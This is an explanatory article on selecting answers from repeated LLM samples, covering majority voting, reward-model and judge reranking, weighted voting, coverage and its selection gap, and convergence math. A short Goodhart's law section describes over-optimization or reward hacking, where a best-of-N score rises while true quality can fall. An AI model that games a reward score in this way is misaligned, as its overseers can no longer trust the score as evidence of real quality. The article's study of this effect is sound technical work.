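# Majority voting and reward-model reranking: choosing one answer from many samples

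## The problem of choosing one answer from many samples

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, usually choosing each token partly at random. It may therefore produce different reasoning and different answers when given the same question twice. Repeated sampling uses this variation by running the model N times on one question, keeping the N independent responses as a sample pool, and returning one answer from the pool.

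A selection method has to choose one answer from the pool of responses, normally without information about which responses are right. Majority voting, or self-consistency, returns the most common final answer, even if fewer than half of the responses give it. Reranking, or best-of-N, scores every response and returns the one with the highest score. The score comes from a reward model, which is trained to rate responses numerically, or from a judge, which is a language model instructed to rate or compare them. Weighted voting combines the two methods by summing the scores of all responses that give the same answer and returning the answer with the largest sum.

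### Sampling and final answers

At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how the program picks one. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, so N runs would give near-identical responses, with nothing to choose between. At temperature 1 it picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. Values in between favour the more likely tokens more strongly than temperature 1 does.

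In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the GSM8K set of grade-school problems, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used temperature 0 when the model had one guess and 0.7 when it had 100. They found by trial that these temperatures worked best. At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) drew 96 responses per problem at temperature 1.0 in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Temperature alone does not guarantee variety. As Cobbe and colleagues trained their generator for more passes over the same data, the share of problems it solved in one guess kept rising, but the share it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then dropped. The model had become overconfident and its guesses were too similar, so they stopped training after two passes.

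A response usually contains reasoning followed by an answer. Voting compares only the answers, so a program must first extract them. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) write the final answer as Z = f(Y), where Y is the model's output and f is the function that reduces it to an answer. On GSM8K every answer is an integer, so matching strings is enough. In harder mathematics, the same number can appear in different forms, such as 1/√3 and √3/3, and a simple count splits their votes. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2025) note in *Iterative Deepening Sampling for Large Language Models* that symbolic checkers can merge such forms, but that this may take on the order of N² comparisons for N responses, and sometimes as long as generating the responses did. For an essay or a software patch, there may be no short answer that two responses could share, so plain counting fails.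 Reranking scores the whole response and does not need the extraction step.

### Coverage and the selection gap

A model's single-sample accuracy on a question is the probability p that it answers correctly, and the average of p over a benchmark is the benchmark's pass@1. Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of questions for which at least one of N responses is correct. For a single question, the chance of at least one correct response is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises quickly with N. A model that succeeds one time in twenty will produce at least one correct response among 100 more than 99% of the time.

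Putting a benchmark's average accuracy into that formula overestimates coverage whenever questions differ in difficulty, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts*. For example, if a benchmark has two questions, with p = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the average is 0.255 and the formula gives 95% coverage from ten samples. The actual coverage is about 55%, because the hard question nearly always stays unsolved.

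In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage by drawing 10,000 responses to each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset, using the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For any smaller number k, they computed for each problem the chance that k responses picked at random from the 10,000 would include at least one correct one. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They also tried voting, reranking and weighted voting on the same responses. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

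The selection gap is the difference between coverage and the accuracy of the returned answer. Returned accuracy is the product of coverage and conditional selection accuracy, which is the chance that the rule picks a correct answer given that the pool holds one. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) argues for reporting all three numbers, and the MATH result shows why. Dividing returned accuracy by coverage shows that conditional selection accuracy fell from about 49% to 42%, even though returned accuracy rose by a percentage point. The problems that extra sampling added to coverage presumably had only a handful of correct responses among thousands, and the rules rarely picked them.

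More recent measurements show gaps of very different sizes. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks on real software, graded by hidden tests. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) covers geometry problems.

| Task and model | N | Single sample | Returned answer | Coverage | Source |
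|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 77% | 87% (voting) | 100% | Bay and Yearick |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 256 | 27% | 45% (voting) | 88% | Bay and Yearick |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 67.0% | 76.4% (judges) | 79.0% | Sunkaraneni and colleagues |
| Formal geometry | 16 | – | 38.0% | 68.9% | *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* |

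The rows can't be used to rank the methods, since task, model and N all differ between them. In the software row, the judges recovered 9.4 of the 12 available points, or 78%. Of the tasks that system still missed, 89% had no working patch among the eight, so better selection could have solved only the other 11%. In geometry, the gap was 22.45 points at 8 samples and 30.94 at 16.

Some of a gap may be due to luck. A random guesser on four-option questions reaches 99% coverage in 16 samples without knowing any of the answers. How much this matters depends on the task. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K responses with correct answers and judged more than 90% of the reasoning sound, including on most of the problems the model seldom solved. In the geometry work, a critic model that wasn't told which answers were correct rejected the reasoning in most of the correct-answer solutions it audited,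 and human auditors agreed with it in all 20 cases they checked. A scorer that looks for sound reasoning therefore has much more of it to find in the GSM8K samples than in the geometry samples.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) separates three reasons why selection fails when a model writes several programs and also writes the tests for choosing among them. First, the selection rule may waste information in the test results, which accounted for a loss of 4.3 to 7.7 percentage points with an established rule, CodeT. Second, the tests may fail to tell right programs from wrong ones. This lost a further 5.4 to 18.6 points that no rule could have recovered from the same results. Third, the pool may contain no correct program, which was true of 57% of tasks on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, even after 500 attempts. Because a vote and a score draw on different evidence, the choice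 between voting and reranking can affect the first two problems, but not the third.

### Reward models and judges

In a few fields, a program can check each response. A proof checker can accept or reject a formal proof, and unit tests can run a piece of code, so coverage turns into accuracy with little extra work. But these checks have faults. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code, and that 35 of 122 problems in another coding dataset had tests that failed solutions the dataset listed as correct. Most questions have no automatic checker, so a learned scorer has to take its place.

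An outcome reward model scores a whole solution. To build theirs, Cobbe and colleagues trained a generator on the GSM8K training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model on these labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. The labels are easy to produce because a program can compare answers with a key, but a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning is mislabelled as correct.

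A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake, then labelled the steps before it correct and that step and all later ones incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Reranking needs one number per solution, so they multiplied the step probabilities to get the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60, so a long solution can score badly even if no single step looks wrong. Other process reward models use the mean, minimum or sum of the step scores.

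Human labels are expensive, so many developers now generate step labels by Monte Carlo estimation. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step is labeled by how often the completions reach the known answer, or by whether any of them do. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared labels of the second kind with human labels and found agreement of only 61% to 67%, depending on the model that wrote the completions. The labels can be wrong because a strong model may recover from an incorrect step, or a weak model may make a mistake after a correct one. There is also some confusion over what a process reward model's score means. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that some researchers use the term for a model that estimates whether a partial solution will end in a correct answer,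 rather than whether its latest step is valid.

Outcome and process reward models are more similar than their names suggest. Uesato and colleagues found that the predictions of their outcome reward model, trained only on final-answer labels, agreed better with the step labels than with the outcome labels, though they warned that this might be specific to GSM8K. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar effect. Its reward model writes out its reasoning and judges each step, then the whole solution, but training rewards only the judgment of the whole solution.

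*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes other reward models that learn general preferences between responses across many kinds of task. Results for reward-model reranking therefore depend heavily on which reward model the experimenters used. Brown and colleagues used only ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, so their flat curve for reranking is stronger evidence about that model than about reranking in general.

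A judge needs a prompt but no training of its own. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the simplest version, which shows the model a question and its own response, asks "Is the answer correct? (Yes/No)", and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Models tend to be overconfident when they score their own answers this way. In their software experiment, Sunkaraneni and colleagues used some judges to accept or reject each patch on its own, then others to compare the surviving patches in pairs. Judges also help to make reward models. *FreePRM* (2025) lists both judges and human annotators as sources of step labels.

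### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is often stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A score used to select responses is a proxy that the system optimizes in place of correctness, and a larger N increases the optimization pressure on it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) works through a mild case in which score and true quality both follow a standard normal distribution, with correlation ρ between them. The best of N scores averages E[max], the expected maximum of N draws, while the true quality of that response averages only ρ × E[max]. With ρ = 0.5 and N = 10, the winner's score is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and its quality about 0.77. At N = 100, the figures are 2.51 and 1.25. Quality still rises, but the score overstates it by a growing amount. With real scorers, true quality can even fall as the score rises, which is called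 over-optimization or reward hacking.

### One pool, three answers

Suppose a model answers one question ten times. The correct answer is 12, and a reward model has given each response a score between 0 and 1.

| Final answer | Responses | Scores | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 3 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
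| 7 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Voting returns 15, which has five responses, while the correct answer, 12, has three. More samples would probably not help, because voting converges on the model's most probable answer, which here appears to be 15. Reranking returns 7 because it uses only the top score, and the reward model badly overrates the single response that gave 7, although it rates every 12 above every 15. Weighted voting returns 12, whose scores total 2.1, compared with 1.5 for 15 and 0.95 for 7. If the system must also show its working, it can follow Uesato and colleagues and return the highest-scoring response with the winning answer, here the one scored 0.8.

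The example shows only that the rules can disagree. If the stray score were 0.75 instead of 0.95, reranking would also return 12. If each score for 15 were raised to 0.5, weighted voting would return 15, with a sum of 2.5. Which of these situations is common in practice has to be measured. Three questions follow: which rule gains more from extra samples, when one overtakes the other, and whether voting is harder to exploit because it has no external score to aim at.

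## How majority voting works and what it converges to

Majority voting needs only a sample pool and a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. For each question, a program goes through five steps:

1. Run the model N times on the same prompt, at a temperature above 0.
2. Extract the final answer from each response.
3. Merge equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2.
4. Count the responses that give each distinct answer.
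5. Return the answer with the highest count, breaking any tie at random or by a fixed rule.

Majority voting selects the answer a that maximizes Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a], where aᵢ is the answer extracted from response i, and 1[aᵢ = a] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

How answers are extracted and counted affects accuracy. The method comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The worked examples in its prompts ended with "The answer is", so the models usually ended the same way, and for arithmetic the parser took the first number after that phrase. Some responses have no readable answer. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) leaves these out of the count, while *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) treats a missing answer as one more candidate that is always wrong. Under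 the second rule, a model that often fails to finish can get a question wrong because "no answer" receives the most votes.

Ties matter most when N is small. With two samples and a random tie-break, the vote is correct with probability p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p, so the second sample does not improve accuracy. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) shows that, for questions with two possible answers, every even N gives the same accuracy as the odd number before it. If a tie counts as wrong, as it does in the voting baseline of Sakai and colleagues, two samples are worse than one. With p = 0.6, accuracy drops from 60% to 36%.

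### The first results

Wang and colleagues proposed voting as a replacement for greedy decoding, which takes a single response at temperature 0. They tested voting on UL2, LaMDA, PaLM and two versions of GPT-3, which range from 20 to 540 billion parameters. They put a few worked examples in each prompt, drew 40 responses per question and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Task | Model | Greedy | Vote over 40 |
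|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| GSM8K | LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| GSM8K | PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | PaLM-540B | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions needing several facts) | PaLM-540B | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | PaLM-540B | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| Tracking coin flips | UL2-20B | 50.4% | 50.5% |
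| Joining last letters of words | UL2-20B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Voting didn't help UL2 on the last two tasks. UL2 never joined the letters correctly under greedy decoding, and on the coin flips, where the answer is yes or no, its accuracy was close to chance. Voting can't help when the model hardly ever gives the right answer or when its answers are evenly split between right and wrong.

The comparison sets 40 responses against one, so the gains required more computation. Most of the gains came from the first few samples, and Wang and colleagues suggested starting with 5 or 10. A single response drawn at random tends to be worse than a greedy one. On AQuA, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and 19.7% with a single random sample. Voting raised its score to 24.9% with five samples and 26.9% with 40.

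Votes can also be weighted by the probability the model assigned to each response. With length-adjusted probabilities, this scored 74.1% for PaLM on GSM8K, against 74.4% for a plain count. The adjusted probabilities were nearly the same for all responses, right or wrong, so they did little to distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. Returning the single most probable response improved accuracy much less than voting did.

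Other signals may be more useful. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, found that correct solutions were shorter on average than incorrect solutions to the same question, and proposed a vote that favours answers whose solutions are more numerous and shorter. Sakai and colleagues split 128 responses into 16 groups and let groups with mixed answers pass some of their weight to groups with similar reasoning. This raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, from 40.7% to 42.2%. Some of that gain could come from resolving ties that their baseline counted as errors. Weights can also come from a reward model, as in weighted voting.

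### Convergence to the mode

Let pₐ be the probability that one response ends in answer a, by whatever reasoning. As N grows, the share of votes for a approaches pₐ by the law of large numbers, so the winner converges to the mode, the answer with the largest pₐ. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares the correct answer with one wrong answer. The chance that the correct answer gets more votes goes to 1 if it is more probable, to 0 if it is less probable, and to ½ if they are equally probable. Apart from exact ties, the limiting accuracy on a benchmark is therefore the share of questions whose mode is correct.

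The mode can have far less than half of the probability. Komiyama and colleagues give the example of a model that produces four answers with probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. If the first is correct, a single sample is right 40% of the time, but a vote over enough samples is almost always right. *CITE* (2026), which develops a statistical test for the mode, notes that the leading answer may be much more probable than any other answer and still less probable than all the others combined.

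Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily find the model's most likely final answer. It follows one line of reasoning, whereas a vote adds up the probability of every line that ends in the same answer. An answer reached in many moderately likely ways may therefore beat one reached in a single likely way. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same final answer more often than incorrect ones do. Voting works when this is true but fails when most samples make the same mistake.

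Merging equivalent answers before counting votes can change which answer is the mode. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.40, but the model writes it as "1/2" with probability 0.22 and as "0.5" with probability 0.18. A wrong answer with probability 0.25 is then more likely than either form, so a program that doesn't merge them will converge to the wrong answer as it draws more samples.

Greater variety in the responses can also hurt majority voting. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) contrasts voting with coverage, which benefits from any probability on the correct answer, while voting needs the correct answer to be the most probable one. A new prompt or a higher temperature may produce correct answers to questions the model never solved before, while making the correct answer no longer the most probable on others.

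Mixing models can make the correct answer the most common one even when each model alone favors a wrong answer. Suppose two models each give the correct answer with probability 0.4, but the first gives a wrong answer X with probability 0.5 and the second gives a different wrong answer Y with probability 0.5. Majority voting with either model alone converges to that model's wrong answer. In an equal mixture, the correct answer still has probability 0.4, but X and Y have only 0.25 each. Komiyama and colleagues estimated the limiting accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, at 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0% for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. A weighted mixture of the two reached 93.3%. The gain over the better model is only one problem, which is too few to measure the effect well.

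### How many samples the vote needs

The error falls exponentially with N, but the rate can be slow. Suppose the correct answer has probability p₁ and each rival k has a smaller probability pₖ. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chance that the vote fails is at most the sum, over all rivals, of exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²).

Each term comes from comparing the correct answer with one rival. Score a response +1 if it votes for the rival, −1 if it votes for the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let D be the total over N responses. The correct answer fails to beat this rival only if D ≥ 0. For any t > 0, the chance of that is at most the average value of e^(tD). Since the responses are independent, this average equals

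(1 − p₁ − pₖ + p₁e^(−t) + pₖe^t)^N.

Setting e^t = √(p₁/pₖ) minimizes the expression and reduces it to (1 − (√p₁ − √pₖ)²)^N. Because 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), this is at most exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²). Summing this bound over all rivals gives an upper bound on the probability that the correct answer loses.

In the distribution above, the correct answer has probability 0.40 and its main rival has 0.25. The difference between their square roots is about 0.132, and its square is about 0.0175, so the main rival's term in the bound falls to 5% at 171 samples. The rivals at 0.20 and 0.15 together add about 0.3 percentage points, so the whole bound falls below 5% at 174 samples. The real error is lower than the bound. By a normal approximation, the chance that the main rival ties or beats the correct answer is 5% at about 80 samples and below 1% at 171.

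If the correct answer has probability 0.25 and a wrong answer has probability 0.40, the same expression becomes an upper limit on the vote's accuracy. The vote is right at most 5% of the time with 171 samples and at most 0.25% of the time with 342, while a single sample is right 25% of the time.

The gap in probability between the top two answers largely determines how many samples the vote needs. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that this number grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of samples. By its formula, 267 samples guarantee an error of at most 5% when Δ = 0.15, but about 60,000 are needed when Δ = 0.01. The proof of convergence in *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses the same gap. The square-root bound also depends on the size of the two probabilities. If the correct answer has probability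 0.20 and a rival has 0.05, the gap is again 0.15, but the rival's term falls to 5% after 60 samples, because fewer votes go to either answer and random variation is less likely to reverse their order.

The number of samples needed varies so much between questions that a fixed N wastes samples on the easy ones. Komiyama and colleagues stop sampling once the leading answer is clear enough. After each response, their program draws many answer distributions that are plausible given the counts so far, with a small allowance for answers that haven't appeared yet. It calculates how often the current leader is the most probable answer in these draws, converts that frequency into a measure of evidence, and stops when the measure passes a threshold. It may stop after three matching responses on one question and use the whole sampling budget on another.

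Such a rule can establish only that the leading answer is the mode. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that when the mode is wrong, larger samples make the wrong answer more stable. It adds that if a developer tunes N on questions whose modes are mostly correct, larger votes can look better overall while hurting accuracy on a minority of questions.

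### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

On a single two-answer question, more votes push accuracy steadily towards either 100% or 0%. A benchmark contains both kinds of question, so its average accuracy can change direction as votes are added. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) observed this with GPT-3.5. In one test, they used 500 claims from AVERITEC, a fact-checking dataset with four possible verdicts for each claim, and accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of samples from 2 to 1,000.

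They call a question easy if the model's most likely answer is correct and hard if it is wrong. On one easy claim, the model gave the correct verdict 67% of the time. On one hard claim, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time. With more votes, accuracy rose on easy questions and fell on hard ones.

The average can turn because the two effects happen at different speeds. One of the mixtures in Liu's paper consists of two-answer questions, 60% of which the model gets right with probability 0.8 and 40% with probability 0.3. Voting then gives these accuracies:

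| N | Easy questions (0.8) | Hard questions (0.3) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 63.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 62.8% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 5.0% | 61.7% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly and then levels off, while accuracy on the hard ones, which are closer to an even split, keeps falling for longer. In the limit of many samples, majority voting is no more accurate than a single response.

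The size of each step has an exact formula. Let q be the chance that one sample is correct. Going from 2n + 1 samples to 2n + 3 can change the result only if the vote was decided by a single response, and it changes accuracy by

C(2n + 1, n + 1) × (q(1 − q))^(n+1) × (2q − 1),

where C(2n + 1, n + 1) is the number of ways to choose n + 1 responses out of 2n + 1. The last factor is positive if q is above one half and negative if it is below. The middle factor controls how fast the changes die out. It is based on 0.16 for the easy questions here and 0.21 for the hard ones, so with each further pair of samples the gain shrinks relative to the loss by a factor of 0.76. From one sample to three, the easy questions add 5.8 points to the average and the hard ones take away 3.4. From five to seven, the two almost exactly cancel.

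Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of samples in a two-type mixture like this one. It gives 5.96 here, close to the true peak at five. With probabilities of 0.65 on easy questions and 0.1 on hard ones, they also find mixtures in which accuracy falls first and recovers later, because the vote now settles faster on the hard questions than on the easy ones.

A developer can't predict which pattern will occur from average single-sample accuracy alone. Liu constructs five sets of questions that all have 75% single-sample accuracy. With more votes, accuracy stays the same on one set, falls on another, rises slowly on a third and reverses direction on the other two. With J labelled samples for each question, a developer can estimate the accuracy of votes up to size J, but without further assumptions the same data are compatible with different results at larger sizes. Chen and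 colleagues predicted accuracy well on AVERITEC by fitting a curve to measurements at 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 samples, but they had to assume the curve's shape. Liu's result means that this assumption needs checking on each new task.

To estimate how accuracy changes with the number of samples k, researchers usually draw subsets from one large pool of responses. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) generated 128 responses to each problem, then drew k of them without replacement and took a majority vote, 500 times for each k. At k = 128, every draw contains the same responses, so the right-hand end of such a curve rests on one vote per problem and is less certain than its smoothness suggests.

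Voting accuracy doesn't usually seem to decline as N grows. Komiyama and colleagues tested 11 open models on mathematics and science questions and report that accuracy generally increases with N, with a few exceptions. Chen and colleagues used an older model and questions with only a handful of options. Having few options may make a wrong mode more likely, because the errors are spread over fewer answers.

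### Text and code that never match exactly

When counting identical answers fails, as it does with essays and programs, several methods use a looser test of agreement among the samples.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method from machine translation, returns the sampled response that is most similar, on average, to the others. Given a similarity function u, it picks the response yᵢ with the largest value of (1/N) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ). If u is 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise, the sum is the vote count and the method is the same as majority voting. For translations, u might measure how many words two versions share, or it might be a model trained to compare them. The quality of the result depends on u. Word overlap, for example, would rate "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" as very similar.

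For code, a voting program can run all the candidates on the same inputs, group those that produce identical outputs, and return one from the largest group. This doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, but a person or another model has to supply the inputs, which determine which programs count as equivalent. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list. A common bug is to set the initial maximum to 0, which gives the wrong result if every number is negative. On the input [3, 1, 2], the buggy and correct programs all return 3 and fall into the same group. A second input, [−5, −2], separates them, because the buggy ones return 0 and the correct ones return −2. The largest group can still be wrong if most of the programs share a bug.

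The radial consensus score (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026, *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*) uses an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into nearby vectors. The method embeds each final answer, scales every vector to length 1, averages the vectors to find a centre, and returns the answer nearest to it. Because the vectors all have length 1, this answer also has the highest average cosine similarity to the pool, so the basic version is minimum Bayes risk decoding with cosine similarity as u. Other versions give more weight to frequent answers, to answers close to many others, or to responses to which the language model gave a higher probability.

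For example, suppose ten responses name a city, with four saying "Boston", three "New York City" and three "NYC". Counting exact strings selects Boston. Suppose the embedding model gives the two names for New York a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.5 to Boston. The average similarity to the pool is then 0.70 for Boston and 0.77 for either name for New York, so New York wins. If the two names had a similarity of only 0.6, their average would be 0.68 and Boston would win again. The choice now depends on how well the embedding model identifies answers that mean the same thing. This could be a problem with numbers, because 12 and 13 may have similar embeddings even though only one of them is correct.

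Nguyen, Gupta and Le tested the method on five open models and seven benchmarks. In their main comparison, which used five of the benchmarks, the basic version did significantly better than voting in 15 of the 25 model-benchmark pairs. With Qwen2.5-3B, it averaged 57.0%, against 51.6% for voting. But the voting results are strangely low. On GSM8K, that model scored 65.0% with greedy decoding, 52.8% with voting and 65.8% with the new score. On a set of four-option logic questions, Llama3.2-3B scored 16.1% with voting, below the 25% expected from guessing. Failures in extracting or merging answers could explain these low scores, and fixing them might close much of the gap between voting and the new method. Their analysis also shows that the basic version fails, as voting does, when the wrong meaning has more support than the right one.

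In universal self-consistency, as Sakai and colleagues describe it, the language model itself reads the candidates and picks the most coherent one, so no similarity function is needed. This works for any kind of text that fits in the prompt, but it replaces counting votes with the model's judgment. The exponential bound therefore no longer applies, and extra samples help only if the model can still recognize the consensus in a longer list.

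## How reranking works and how it depends on the scorer

Reranking starts from the same pool of samples as voting, but it scores each response and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Each score depends on one response alone, so an answer that occurs only once in the pool can win, whether it is right or wrong.

### Turning step scores into one score

If the scorer is a process reward model, the program must first combine the step scores into one. The minimum rule takes the lowest step score, the product rule multiplies all of them, and the last-step rule takes the final one. These rules can choose different solutions from the same pool:

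| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten steps at 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.85, 0.90 | 0.85 | **0.77** | 0.90 |
| C | 0.99, 0.30, 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.29 | **0.99** |

The minimum rule avoids the product rule's penalty on long solutions such as A, but it treats a solution with one doubtful step the same as one with five equally doubtful steps. The last-step rule ignores the low score in the middle of solution C. That makes sense if each score estimates the chance that the solution so far will end in a correct answer, because the last score then takes the whole solution into account. If each score rates only the latest step, the rule discards the evidence from all the earlier steps.

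### The success condition

Reranking picks the response with the highest score in the pool, so it succeeds exactly when the best-scored correct response scores higher than the best-scored wrong one.

Rakhsha and colleagues point out that whether the top-scoring response is correct depends on how many correct and wrong responses there are and on how the scorer distributes its scores within each group. Group size matters because the maximum of many scores tends to be higher than the maximum of a few. If each sample is correct with probability p, N samples contain about Np correct responses and N(1 − p) wrong ones, so both groups grow in proportion to N. Once the pool is large enough to contain correct responses, drawing more samples also gives wrong responses more chances to score highly.

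Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for scores without ties. Let H(y) be the probability that a random response scores below y. A response with score y wins if the other N − 1 responses all score below y, which has probability H(y)^(N−1). Any of the N responses could be the winner, and each is correct with probability p, so

accuracy = N × p × (the average of H(y)^(N−1) over the scores y of correct responses).

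If every correct response scores above every wrong one, the probability that reranking selects a correct response from N independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability that a single sample is correct. This is the coverage formula. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the probability is p for every N.

Real scorers fall between these extremes. Rakhsha and colleagues took one mathematics question from MMLU-Pro that Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 30% of the time. Reranking with the reward model ArmoRM raised the success rate, but it stayed below 80% even at large N. On about 175 of 500 such questions, reranking 64 responses had between a 10% and a 90% chance of success, so a fresh pool of 64 could easily produce a different result. Voting becomes more predictable as N grows because it converges to the model's most likely answer, but the result of reranking may still depend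 partly on which responses happen to be sampled.

### Why the highest scores matter most

A common measure of a scorer is its pairwise ranking accuracy A, the chance that it scores a random correct response above a random wrong one. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, reranking two samples gives a correct answer when both are correct, or when only one is correct and it scores higher. Its accuracy is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)A, which is higher than the single-sample accuracy p exactly when A is above one half.

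In larger pools, the winner comes from the upper end of one of the two score distributions. Pairwise accuracy reveals little about those upper ends, since most random pairs consist of two ordinary scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the case in which both sets of scores follow normal distributions. Suppose that half of all responses are correct, and that two scorers both give correct responses a mean score of 1 and wrong responses a mean of 0. They differ only in how widely the scores spread:

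| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, correct responses | 1.5 | 1 |
| Standard deviation, wrong responses | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pairwise ranking accuracy | 71% | 71% |
| Share correct among responses above 2 | 92% | 64% |
| Share correct among responses above 4 | 99.9% | 26% |
| Share correct among responses above 6 | nearly 100% | 1% |

As N grows, the winning score rises and reranking moves down these last three rows. Its accuracy approaches 100% with scorer A and 0% with scorer B. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m). As m grows, the difference in means stays fixed but the difference in spread is multiplied by a growing term, so the group with the larger spread eventually wins. If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean wins in the limit.

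Even a scorer of the first kind improves results slowly as N grows. With a perfect check, the chance of failure falls exponentially with N, but Yano and colleagues show that it falls only as a power of N when scores are normally distributed.

They also examined actual scores by applying six reward models to existing pools of 10,000 responses for 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong responses often varied more, as with scorer B. When scores follow this pattern, accuracy can decline at large N. The normal distribution is only an approximation, though, and a reward model whose scores stop at 1 cannot have an unlimited upper tail.

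With scorer B, it would be better to ignore the differences among scores above 2. As the number of samples grows, choosing at random among the responses that score above 2 approaches 64% accuracy, while choosing the highest-scoring response is almost always wrong. Iyengar describes the general trade-off. Random choice has the average accuracy of all responses above the threshold, while choosing the top score has the accuracy of responses at the very top of the range, and which is higher depends on the scorer.

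### What the ROC curve determines

Any score becomes a pass/fail test if we accept only the responses that reach some threshold. The true positive rate T is the share of correct responses that pass, and the false positive rate F is the share of wrong responses that pass. Lowering the threshold raises both rates towards 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots T against F over all thresholds. A scorer no better than chance gives a diagonal line, while a perfect one reaches T = 1 at F = 0. The area under the curve equals the pairwise ranking accuracy.

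Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, prove that reranking accuracy on a question depends only on p and this curve. If a trained reward model and a prompted judge have the same curve on that question, they give the same accuracy at every N. The formula is

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

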